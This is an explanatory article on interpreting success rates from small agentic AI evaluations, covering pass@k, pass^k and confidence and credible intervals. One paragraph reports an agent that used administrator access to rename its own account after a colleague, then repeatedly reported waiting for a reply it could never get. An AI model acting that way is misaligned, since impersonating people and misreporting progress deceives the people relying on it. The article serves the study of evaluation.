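# Interpreting and reporting success rates from small agentic evaluations with repeated attempts

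## Tasks, attempts and what a success rate measures

An agentic evaluation tests whether an AI system can act in a computer environment to complete a task, such as repairing a program, paying an invoice or reproducing a published experiment. Older benchmarks mostly compare a model's answers to questions with an answer key. An agent instead works through dozens or hundreds of steps, and its result depends on the state of the environment when it stops. Developers run these evaluations to see whether a new version is better than the last one, buyers use them to choose between products, and safety testers use them to judge whether a system has a dangerous skill.

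Evaluators usually report the result as one percentage, the share of tasks that the agent solved. Suites of long tasks often contain only five to fifty tasks, so the percentage is a rough estimate. Evaluators also use "success rate" for several different quantities, which can differ by tens of percentage points for the same agent.

### What happens in one attempt

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical suite of 77 tasks. Each task has four parts: a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off virtual computer) with the files and tools, a configuration for the run, and a verifier, which is a program that checks the result. The agent reads the instruction, then types commands and reads their output until it succeeds or three hours have passed. One task is to repair a pipeline that audits climate data, and another is to play chess against a superhuman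 engine, with a score for how long the agent survives.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that assembles what the model reads, calls tools, tracks state and schedules checks. A score therefore describes the model and harness together, and the same model in a different harness counts as a different agent for statistical purposes.

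Wang and colleagues also retell a failed run that shows what a single zero in a results table can represent. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a code repository's address over the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged in as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, and the agent had not copied the repository.

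A grader turns such a run into a verdict. The grader may be a program, another model with a written rubric, or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The success rate also depends on the pass mark. In Li and colleagues' suite, which gives partial credit, the strongest model (GPT-6-astra) completed 42.9% of the tasks exactly, reached at least 0.95 of full marks on 48.1%, and had an average mark of 0.69. Any of these could be reported as "the success rate". The statistics below need a pass or fail for each attempt, so they apply only once the pass mark is fixed.

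An attempt is one complete run of the agent on one task from a fresh start. Anthropic calls it a trial, and others call it a run, sample or rollout. Attempts at the same task can end differently because the model picks its words partly at random and, in some suites, a second model plays a customer whose replies also vary. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) measured this effect with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 programming tasks. It notes that most papers run each task once. Even averaged over 500 tasks, a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used.

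### Why the suites stay small

Each task is expensive to write, and so is every agent run on it. For *EarthVerse* (2026), a suite about natural hazards, six doctoral-level experts and twenty undergraduates spent an average of more than 50 hours each reviewing the tasks, or over 1,300 hours in total. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a suite of office work in law, banking and consulting, drew on 256 professionals with a mean of 12.9 years of experience. Even so, when experts who had not seen its tasks before worked through 96 of them from scratch, 10% had a minor fault in the prompt, scoring rubric or metadata.

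Running costs depend heavily on the model. One pass through Li and colleagues' 77 tasks costs about $285 with the cheapest model they tried and about $30,581 with GPT-6-astra. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one evaluation on PaperBench, where an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500, including about $1,320 for the model that does the grading. Eight repetitions would cost more than $75,000 for a single agent. RE-Bench, a suite of research engineering problems, has only seven environments, each of which may use up to six high-end processors for eight hours.

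Tasks also become less useful for measuring agents as the agents improve. In its *February 2026 progress report*, the evaluation group METR called even its enlarged suite "nearly saturated", so it had to design still longer tasks.

Some evaluators argue for small suites. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks for *τ-bench*, choosing to check a small set carefully and run many attempts at each task rather than write more tasks. Anthropic tells product teams that 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures are a good start, because changes to an agent early in development tend to have large, visible effects. It adds that more mature agents may need larger suites to detect smaller effects. This advice is sensible for comparing two versions of one agent, but it gives much less support for using a small suite to estimate how often the agent succeeds.

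### Nine of ten

A hypothetical company announces that its agent "solved 9 of 10 tasks" but does not say how many attempts it allowed per task.

Let M be the number of tasks and N the number of attempts at each task. Task i has a success probability p_i, the chance that one attempt by this agent succeeds, and c_i is the number of successes observed in the N attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses the same setup and points out that p_i measures difficulty relative to one agent and one grader; another agent may succeed more or less often on the same task. In the announcement, M is 10, but N and the rule that turned the attempts into "solved" are unknown.

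"Solved 9 of 10 tasks" could describe the results of at least three different procedures. If the company made one attempt at each task, then nine attempts succeeded and one failed, and 90% estimates the average of the p_i. If it allowed up to five attempts and counted a task as failed only when all five failed, an agent with a 37% chance of success on each attempt at every task would solve 9 of 10 on average. If it made five attempts at each task and counted only the tasks solved all five times, the agent would need a chance of about 98% on each attempt to reach the same average.

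Even when the rule is known, the figure is an estimate and needs a range around it. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated evaluations, produces ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and a prior, which describes how plausible each value was before the data were seen. For nine successes in ten single attempts, most standard formulas for either kind of interval give a lower end near 60%. Both definitions depend on a "true value", which can be defined in more than one way.

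### These ten tasks, or tasks like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on a fixed set of test items, while *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set. For agents and tasks, plainer names are the fixed-suite rate and the task-population rate.

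NIST's *New Report*, which announces the work, pairs each rate with a question. For the fixed-suite rate, (p_1 + … + p_M)/M, the question is "how well does the system perform on this specific benchmark?" For the task-population rate, it is "how well would it perform across the larger population of similar questions?" The fixed-suite rate is enough for a developer who wants to know whether last night's change broke anything, since the same tasks will be run again tomorrow. A buyer almost never wants that rate, because the buyer's own work is not among the ten tasks and the buyer needs to know how the system will do on the next task of that kind.

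Running more attempts per task reduces uncertainty about the fixed-suite rate much more than uncertainty about the task-population rate. Milletarì and Kundu point out that enough independent attempts can make the first uncertainty as small as one likes, but even perfect knowledge of every p_i in the suite leaves uncertainty about the tasks nobody tried. NIST accordingly finds wider intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy in its own data, and warns that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the task population it was drawn from. If the company that scored 9 of 10 reran its ten tasks a thousand times each, it would know the fixed-suite rate almost exactly but would still have data on only ten tasks from the population.

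The two rates can also differ because the suite's mix of tasks differs from the population's. Milletarì and Kundu give a toy population in which three quarters of the tasks are of a kind the agent solves 20% of the time and one quarter are of a kind it solves 80% of the time. The task-population rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. A suite with one task of each kind has a fixed-suite rate of 0.5, however many attempts the agent makes at each task.

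Generalizing from the suite to the population therefore requires an assumption, usually that the tasks are independent random draws from that population. Real suites are rarely built that way. A team that follows Anthropic's advice and collects its tasks from real failures gets a suite that is, by design, harder than ordinary use. When a vendor picks the tasks, the suite can be easier than ordinary use. Readers of the invented announcement would want to know who chose the ten tasks and what they were chosen from.

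### At least once, or every time

The other ambiguity, over repeated attempts, has standard names. Three quantities are in common use:

- pass@1, the single-attempt success rate, is the average over tasks of p_i.
- pass@k is the average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the average over tasks of p_i^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

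All three measures are equal at k = 1. As k grows, pass@k never decreases and pass^k never increases. Each measure can describe either the fixed suite or the population of tasks, so a complete description of a rate includes both which measure it is and which of these it describes.

pass@k comes from code generation. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credit the metric to Kulal and colleagues (2019), who generated k programs per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them passed its tests. Chen and colleagues read pass@k as the result of an oracle that picks the best of k samples with knowledge of the tests, and their figures show how much the oracle contributes. One of their models, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the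 problems. When the experimenters had to choose one of the 100 without running the tests, and took the one to which the model itself gave the highest average probability per token, the rate was 44.5%. A high pass@k is thus worth having where the user can cheaply tell a good result from a bad one, as a programmer with a test suite can. It is worth a good deal less where a wrong attempt looks like a right one, or does damage before anyone checks.

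Yao and colleagues tested agents that changed orders and rebooked flights for simulated customers. They introduced pass^k because a company that handles the same request thousands of times wants it handled properly each time. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Raising the 61% average to the eighth power would have given 2%. Pass^8 is higher because it raises each task's success rate to the eighth power before averaging, and the agent was nearly certain to succeed on some tasks.

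### Estimating from a handful of attempts

Nobody observes p_i. What an evaluator has is c successes in N attempts at a task, and the obvious move is to put c/N in place of p_i in the definitions. Chen and colleagues show that for pass@k this gives a biased answer, one that is off even on average. They use instead

pass@k for one task ≈ 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b exceeds a. Yao and colleagues give the counterpart

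pass^k for one task ≈ C(c, k) / C(N, k).

For each task, the evaluator takes every possible group of k attempts out of the N and calculates the share of groups with at least one success, or the share with only successes. Each group is a fair set of k attempts, so the share is right on average. In both cases the evaluator then averages the shares over the tasks.

If attempts 1, 3 and 4 at a task succeed and attempts 2 and 5 fail, then N = 5 and c = 3. For k = 2, there are C(5, 2) = 10 pairs of attempts. Only the pair (2, 5) contains no success (C(2, 2) = 1), so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Three pairs, (1, 3), (1, 4) and (3, 4), contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3. Plugging in c/N = 0.6 for p would instead give 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 for pass@2 and 0.6² = 0.36 for pass^2. On average, this shortcut understates the benefit of retries and overstates the agent's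 consistency. For k = 2, the average error is p(1 − p)/N in each direction, which is about 0.05 when p = 0.6 and N = 5 and shrinks as N grows.

The formulas require N to be at least k and fixed in advance. They don't apply to an evaluation that stops at the first success, because its c can never exceed 1. If the company's 9 of 10 came from one attempt per task, its data give an estimate of pass@1, but estimating pass@k for any larger k requires further assumptions.

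The definitions also assume that attempts at a task are independent, each with the same chance p_i of success whatever happened in the others. In τ-bench, every attempt at a task starts with the same database and customer brief, and only the sampling of the agent's and the customer's messages differs, so the attempts are about as close to independent as one can get. The assumption fails if an agent keeps notes from an earlier attempt, if one attempt leaves files behind for the next, or if a service outage disrupts a whole batch. In such cases, the result can still be calculated and still describes the recorded attempts, but it no longer predicts what k new attempts would do.

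*E-Bench* (2026) shows how far apart the three quantities can be in practice. It tests multi-step tool use and gives each agent three attempts per task. The best agent, Kimi-K3, could be advertised with any of three figures: a pass@3 of 87.62%, an average over single attempts of 73.79%, or a pass^3 of 58.82%.

### Eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on tasks in two simulated banks. In 25 single-turn tasks, the agent gets one assignment and no further messages from the user. In another 25 multi-turn tasks, it works with a simulated manager who supplies information, approves payments and changes his mind. Each model attempted every task eight times, and an attempt counted as a full pass only if it met every requirement that applied.

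On the single-turn tasks, Gemini 4 Argon passed 77 of 200 attempts, a pass@1 of 38.5%. It passed 19 of the 25 tasks at least once, for a pass@8 of 76%. It passed no task on all eight attempts, so its pass^8 is 0%. One could use the same 200 attempts to report that the agent solves about three quarters of the tasks or that it solves none reliably.

Gemini's pass^8 estimate is zero, but Rupawalla's counts for each task show that it passed six tasks seven times out of eight. An agent with a true chance of 7/8 on a task passes all eight attempts about a third of the time, so repeating the whole evaluation could easily produce one or two tasks with eight passes. The estimate is unstable because k equals N, so each task contributes either 0 or 1. The pass^4 estimate of 12.9% is more stable because it uses all seventy groups of four attempts at each task.

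On the multi-turn tasks the choice of metric turns the ranking upside down.

| Model (multi-turn, 25 tasks) | Single attempts passed | Tasks passed at least once in 8 | Tasks passed 8 times in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |

Grok ranks first by pass@8 and last by pass^8, and Sol does the reverse. Opus leads by pass@1, where Grok and Gemini tie exactly. The numbers are small (Sol's 20% is five tasks), and Rupawalla found the multi-turn differences in pass@1 inconclusive once he allowed for uncertainty. He also does not extend his results beyond this suite to banking work in general. Still, the pattern is too regular to be explained by one odd task. Sol passed a task on verifying a payment's beneficiary in all eight attempts and Grok in none, while Grok passed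 a review of loan conditions six times and Sol never did.

### Two agents with the same pass@1

Two hypothetical agents could both have a pass@1 of 0.9 on the ten tasks in the announcement. Agent A always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth, while Agent B has a 90% chance of success on each task and so can fail on any of them.

| k | A: pass@k | A: pass^k | B: pass@k | B: pass^k |
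|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.729 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | over 0.9999 | 0.430 |

Allowing retries doesn't raise A's success rate, but it lets B solve nearly every task. Requiring every attempt to succeed doesn't lower A's rate either, while B succeeds on all eight attempts at a task less than half the time. Anthropic's guide says that by k = 10, pass@k is near 100% and pass^k falls to 0%. That is a fair description of agents like B, which have a middling chance of success on each task. For A, pass@k and pass^k are equal at every k.

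Among agents with a pass@1 of 0.9, A has the lowest possible pass@k and the highest possible pass^k, while B has the highest possible pass@k and the lowest possible pass^k. Real agents fall in between, and Bank-World shows how widely they vary. If Sol's 42.5% success rate applied equally to every multi-turn task, it would pass about 99% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts and almost none all eight times. Its actual rates of 56% and 20% place it a long way towards A, whereas Grok's 88% and 0% place it much closer to B.

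Which agent is better depends on the user. Someone using A has to find out what kind of task the tenth one is and give such tasks to a person, but can then leave the rest to A unchecked. B needs a reliable check after every attempt, and a second attempt when the check fails.

A score of 9 out of 10 from single attempts is consistent with both A and B. A second attempt at the failed task would help to tell them apart, because A is certain to fail again and B has only a one in ten chance of failing. A success would rule out A, and another failure would be ten times as likely from A as from B.

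## Intervals for a few tasks tried once each

Suppose the company that announced 9 of 10 made one attempt at each task. Let x be the number of tasks solved out of M, so x = 9 and M = 10. Suppose also, for now, that the agent has the same chance p of solving each task and that no attempt affects another. The score then follows the binomial distribution, so the chance of solving exactly x tasks is C(M, x) p^x (1 − p)^(M−x). An agent with p = 0.9 scores 10 of 10 in 35% of evaluations, 9 in 39%, 8 in 19%, and 7 or fewer in 7%.

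To compute an interval, we reverse that calculation, starting from the score and finding the values of p that could plausibly have produced it. Several methods do this, and they give nearly the same interval for a thousand tasks but quite different ones for ten.

### The normal approximation

Most textbooks teach the normal approximation, also called the Wald interval. One result is either 1 or 0 and has variance p(1 − p), so the observed share of successes in M tasks has variance p(1 − p)/M. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results follows roughly a normal, bell-shaped distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Nobody knows p, so the formula uses the observed share p̂ = x/M in its place:

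p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/M).

For 9 of 10 this is 0.9 ± 1.96 × 0.095, or 71.4% to 108.6%. A success rate can't exceed 100%, and cutting the upper end back to 100% still leaves the lower end too high. Every better method puts the lower end at least about ten points lower.

The problem is worse with a perfect score. When p̂ = 1, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if ten successes proved that the agent never fails. An agent with a true rate of 90% gets a perfect score in 35% of evaluations, and the interval excludes the true rate in all of them. It also excludes the true rate in the few evaluations with very low scores, so this "95%" interval contains the true rate in only 65% of evaluations of that agent.

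Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, computed normal intervals for real results from a 20-question test of tool use, in which an agent has to spell out strings with 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

The interval becomes more reliable with more tasks, but slowly and unevenly. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true rate is 50%, the interval contains it 95.1% of the time with 17 tasks, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. These figures jump because the number of successes must be whole. A common textbook rule is to use the formula only if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five or ten. With 40 tasks both are 20, well above that threshold, but the interval still contains the true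 rate less than 95% of the time.

### Clopper-Pearson

The normal formula replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve and uses the observed rate in place of the true rate, p, to calculate the spread. The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, avoids both substitutions. It contains every possible value of p that the observed score does not rule out.

The lower end of the interval is the success rate p at which an agent would score 9 or more only 2.5% of the time. The chance of such a score is 10p^9(1 − p) + p^10, which is 1.1% at p = 0.5, 4.6% at p = 0.6 and 2.5% at p = 0.555. The upper end is the value of p at which an agent would score 9 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. That chance is 1 − p^10, which falls to 2.5% at p = 0.9975. The interval for 9 of 10 is therefore 55.5% to 99.7%.

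The interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, or 5% in total. Statisticians call it "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution itself. Its coverage (the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true value) is at least 95% for any p.

### Wilson

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal curve but drops the other substitution. It too considers each candidate p, and it uses that candidate's own spread, √(p(1 − p)/M), to judge whether the observed share is too far away. It keeps every p for which

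|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/M).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation. For 9 of 10 it is 13.84p² − 21.84p + 8.1 = 0, with solutions 0.596 and 0.982, so the interval is 59.6% to 98.2%. In general, with z = 1.96, the ends are

[x + z²/2 ± z√(x(M − x)/M + z²/4)] / (M + z²).

Its midpoint for 9 of 10 is 79%. Since z² is nearly 4, the midpoint is close to the success rate after adding two successes and two failures to the data. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, turned this into a method for beginners, which is to add the four imaginary results and then use the ordinary normal formula. This changes 9 of 10 to 11 of 14 and gives an interval of about 57% to 100%.

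### Intervals from a prior

To get a credible interval, we start with the prior, a curve over all values of p. We multiply this curve by the probability of the observed score, which for 9 of 10 is proportional to p^9(1 − p), then rescale the result to a total probability of one, which gives the posterior.

The simplest prior is uniform, meaning that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The posterior is then proportional to the likelihood, p^9(1 − p), which makes it a Beta(10, 2) distribution. Its mean is 10/12, or 83%. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% credible interval of 58.7% to 97.7%. Other Beta priors are just as easy to use, since a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + x, b + M − x) posterior.

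The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), somewhat favours rates near 0 and 1. After 9 successes in 10 attempts, it gives Beta(9.5, 1.5) and an interval of 61.9% to 98.9%. This interval can also be justified without relying on anyone's beliefs. The lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is the 2.5% point of Beta(9, 2), and its upper end is the 97.5% point of Beta(10, 1). The Jeffreys interval takes both ends from Beta(9.5, 1.5), whose parameters are halfway between those of the other two. Brown and colleagues therefore treat it as a Clopper-Pearson interval with the excess width removed.

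### Perfect scores and zeros

With 10 of 10 successes, the upper end of most intervals is 100%, so only the lower end is informative. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit is the success rate at which ten straight successes would occur 2.5% of the time, which is 0.025^(1/10), or 69.2%. By symmetry, the interval for 0 of 10 runs from 0% to 30.8%.

| Method | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
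| Normal approximation | 71.4% to 108.6% | 100% to 100% | 0% to 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 55.5% to 99.7% | 69.2% to 100% | 0% to 30.8% |
| Wilson | 59.6% to 98.2% | 72.2% to 100% | 0% to 27.8% |
| Uniform prior | 58.7% to 97.7% | 71.5% to 99.8% | 0.2% to 28.5% |
| Jeffreys prior | 61.9% to 98.9% | 78.3% to 100% | 0% to 21.7% |

The Jeffreys limits for the extreme scores are the least safe of the alternatives. Brown and colleagues found that these limits make coverage drop sharply when the true rate is near 0 or 1, and suggest using the Clopper-Pearson limits for those scores instead.

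The rule of three is a shortcut for a score of zero. An agent with success rate p fails all M tasks with probability (1 − p)^M. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of approximately 3/M, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 0 successes in 50 tasks, the 95% upper bound is about 6%. With 0 in 10, the rule gives 30%, slightly above the 25.9% from solving the equation exactly. The rule gives only an upper bound, so the full 5% error probability is on one side, whereas the table's intervals have 2.5% on each side. Agresti and Coull give 3.69/M as the two-sided equivalent.

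A safety tester who sees an agent fail all ten attempts at a dangerous task therefore can't rule out a success rate of 25%. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would take about 300 attempts, all failures.

### How often the intervals are right

Measuring coverage requires knowing the true rate, so Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true rates evenly from between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated these 80,000 simulated evaluations with five random seeds. For every evaluation they computed each type of interval at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, then counted how often each type contained the true rate.

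They also tested the bootstrap, a popular method that imitates repeated sampling. The computer picks ten results at random from the ten observed ones, allowing repeats, and records the share of successes. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range of the middle 95% of those shares. For 9 of 10 successes, the range is 70% to 100%. For 10 of 10, every resample contains only successes, so the interval has no width, like the normal interval.

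The normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Coverage for the Wilson and uniform-prior intervals stayed close to the target at every sample size, while coverage for Clopper-Pearson was above the target.

These averages can also be calculated exactly. Agresti and Coull did this in 1998 for several sample sizes, including 30 and 100, again with the true rate spread evenly from 0 to 1. The columns for 3 and 10 come from the same calculation.

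| Average coverage of a 95% interval | 3 tasks | 10 tasks | 30 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 50% | 77% | 87.5% | 92.2% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 99.5% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Uniform prior | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The figure is 50% because the four possible scores on three tasks are equally likely when all true rates are equally likely, and the normal interval has zero width for two of those scores (0 and 3).

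The perfect row for the uniform prior is less impressive than it looks because the simulation draws its true rates from exactly the distribution the method assumes, which guarantees average coverage of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues also tested cases where the two differ. They kept the uniform prior for the analysis but drew the true rates from narrow ranges around 83%, 50% or 17%, or fixed them at 50%, 80% or 95%. With few questions, the mismatch mostly made the Bayesian intervals too wide, and the problem faded quickly as questions were added. These results are reassuring about the uniform prior, but they don't cover the effect of a strong, mistaken prior.

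### The advice they dispute

Miller (2024) supported the normal formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller urged AI developers to publish standard errors, which few did, and recommended computing them with the central limit theorem. Bowyer and colleagues list the paper among several recent works that recommend or use the formula for evaluating language models.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller says that the theorem applies to evaluations with a large number of questions, and the examples range from 164 to 9,622 questions. Even with 164 questions, the choice of formula hardly matters. For 137 successes, the normal interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and Wilson's is 77.1% to 88.4%. But Miller gives no minimum, so someone with ten tasks could use the method without any warning that it no longer works. Bowyer and colleagues also decline to name a threshold. They argue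 that none is needed, because Wilson and Bayesian intervals are as easy to compute and do no worse on large suites.

Much of Miller's paper doesn't depend on the normal curve. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population, which makes explicit what the score is meant to estimate, and asks developers to report the number of questions beside the score. Miller also warns against lowering a model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its outputs are) just to get steadier scores, since this changes the behaviour being tested and can make results vary more from question to question. Finally, Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, which matters even more when there are only ten questions.

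### Guaranteed or typical coverage

Among the methods that work, the main dispute is over whether 95% should be the minimum coverage or the average. Clopper-Pearson guarantees the minimum, but its intervals are wider. For 9 successes in 10 tasks, its interval is about 15% wider than Wilson's. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) expresses this difference as the number of extra observations Clopper-Pearson needs to get an interval of the same expected length. When an agent evaluation tries each task once, every extra observation requires writing and running another long task.

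Agresti and Coull think Clopper-Pearson's guaranteed coverage isn't worth the wider intervals. They argue that most people who use a 95% interval expect the method to be correct about 95% of the time across the problems they use it on, and aren't particularly interested in the worst possible case. By that standard, Wilson's interval is clearly better. With ten tasks, its coverage is closer to 95% than Clopper-Pearson's for 96% of possible true rates. Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of 40 or fewer.

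Wilson's worst case is bad, however, as the example of 9 of 10 shows. The interval for that score ends at 98.2%. If the agent's true rate is slightly higher, only a perfect score gives an interval that contains it, and the agent gets a perfect score just 0.982^10 = 83.5% of the time. Coverage drops below 90% for about 2% of possible rates, all close to 0 or 1. For a very reliable agent, the error is at least tolerable to a buyer, because the interval makes the agent look worse than it is. Near zero, a single lucky success makes a rare dangerous skill look more common than it is, which is also the safer mistake.

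Some statisticians object to using intervals whose coverage can fall below 95%. In a comment published with the paper by Brown and colleagues, George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta, in another comment, pointed out that Clopper-Pearson isn't the only interval that guarantees at least 95% coverage. More elaborate methods search by computer for shorter intervals with the same guarantee. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) describes one of these, Blaker's interval, as often shorter than Clopper-Pearson, although it can occasionally consist of separate pieces. Brown and colleagues replied that the intervals Corcoran and Mehta favoured could still be 8% to 10% longer on average than Jeffreys or Wilson. They added that most statistical models are only approximately true, so the actual coverage is approximate in any case.

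That reply is especially strong for small agent suites, because the guarantee holds only if the attempts are independent and, for claims about other tasks, only if the suite is a random sample. A vendor who chose the ten tasks can shift the result by much more than the few points of coverage at issue here. Wilson is a sensible default. Clopper-Pearson is worth using, despite its wider intervals, when somebody will hold the evaluator to the stated 95%, as in a contract or a safety commitment.

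### How much the prior matters

Switching from the uniform to the Jeffreys prior moves the lower end of the interval for 9 successes in 10 tasks by about three points. Both priors are meant to contain little information. An evaluator can instead choose a prior that reflects real opinions about the agent, but ten tasks may not provide enough data to outweigh it.

A sceptic might use a Beta(2, 8) prior, with a mean of 20%, and an optimist a Beta(8, 2) prior, with a mean of 80%. Each prior's parameters sum to ten, so it counts for as much as the ten results.

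| Prior | Posterior after 9 of 10 | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 8) | Beta(11, 9) | 55% | 34% to 76% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(10, 2) | 83% | 59% to 98% |
| Optimistic, Beta(8, 2) | Beta(17, 3) | 85% | 67% to 97% |

After seeing the same evaluation, the sceptic and the optimist still have means 30 percentage points apart. If they had seen 90 successes in 100 tasks, their means would be 84% and 89%.

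A strong prior can also make coverage very poor. If the agent's true rate is 90%, the sceptic's interval never contains it after ten tasks, since even a score of 10 of 10 gives an interval that ends just below 80%. An analyst couldn't detect this from the calculation alone. Bowyer and colleagues didn't examine this problem in their mismatch tests, because they used a uniform prior for the analysis in all of them.

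An informative prior is better based on data than on the analyst's optimism or pessimism. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ran six well-known models ten times each on 50 questions and used the results as background knowledge for placing a new model among the six. With 20 questions, the most probable place had a probability of at least 65% for each of the five models they tested. With ten or fewer, it dropped below 50%, so ten questions were too few to place a model confidently, even with the help of good background knowledge.

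A uniform or Jeffreys prior is useful for a published claim because readers with different opinions can start from the same result. Anyone who prefers another prior can redo the calculation from the two numbers, 9 and 10.

### When the tasks differ in difficulty

So far we have assumed that every task has the same p. Real suites mix easy and hard tasks, and how this affects the interval depends on which rate is being estimated.

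For the fixed-suite rate, the binomial formula overstates the uncertainty. If p̄ is that rate, the variance of the score over repeated runs of the same suite is

Σ p_i(1 − p_i) = M p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (p_i − p̄)².

The first term on the right is the binomial variance, and unequal difficulty can only make the score's variance smaller than that. Agent A from the previous section is an extreme case. It always solves nine tasks and always fails the tenth, so it scores 9 every time and the variance is zero. Miller works through a milder case in which difficulty is spread evenly, so that p_i takes every value from 0 to 1 equally often. Differences between tasks then account for a third of the binomial variance, and only the other two thirds would appear in reruns of the same suite.

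The evaluator can't subtract that third, because a single pass or fail per task doesn't show how much the p_i differ. Estimating the differences takes several attempts per task. With one attempt each, the binomial interval is a cautious choice.

Mattner and Tasto (2014) proved in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* that the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval keeps its guaranteed coverage for the average of unequal success rates, at any confidence level of 50% or more. The result doesn't extend to every interval that works for equal rates. They give a counterexample for another exact method with two trials.

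They also corrected several papers that had wrongly assumed one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds were equally robust. With ten tasks, the coverage of a 95% bound can fall only slightly, to 94.9%, and only the lower bound after a single success and the upper bound after a single failure need changing. For 9 of 10, the corrected upper bound is 99.50% instead of 99.49%, and the lower bound stays at 60.6%. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (2022) gives a compact formula for the best such one-sided bound at any confidence level.

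The binomial interval isn't conservative for the task-population rate. If each task is an independent random draw from the population, the chance of success on it before the draw is the population average. If that average is 35%, the score on ten tasks is binomial with p = 0.35, whether every task has a 35% success rate or some have 20% and the rest 80%. The intervals above therefore have the coverage already described.

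These intervals assume that the tasks were drawn at random. If a suite builder instead takes five tasks of each kind from that mixture, the interval will centre near 50%, not 35%. Ten bugs from the same code repository may also provide less information than ten unrelated bugs, because the results on them may be correlated. The formula uses only the number of successes and the number of tasks, so it gives the same interval whether the tasks were sampled at random or chosen to make the results look good.

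### Nine against six

Suppose a second agent attempts the same ten tasks once each and solves six. Because both agents faced the same tasks, we can compare them task by task. Only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed are evidence about which is better. Computing an interval for each agent and checking whether the two overlap discards useful information, because it ignores which tasks those were.

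In this example, both agents solved the same six tasks and failed the same one, and only the first agent solved the other three. If the agents were equally good, each of those three disagreements would be equally likely to favour either agent, and all three would favour the same agent with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. This is the p-value from the exact paired test, so a lead of 9 to 6 would not be unusual between equally good agents.

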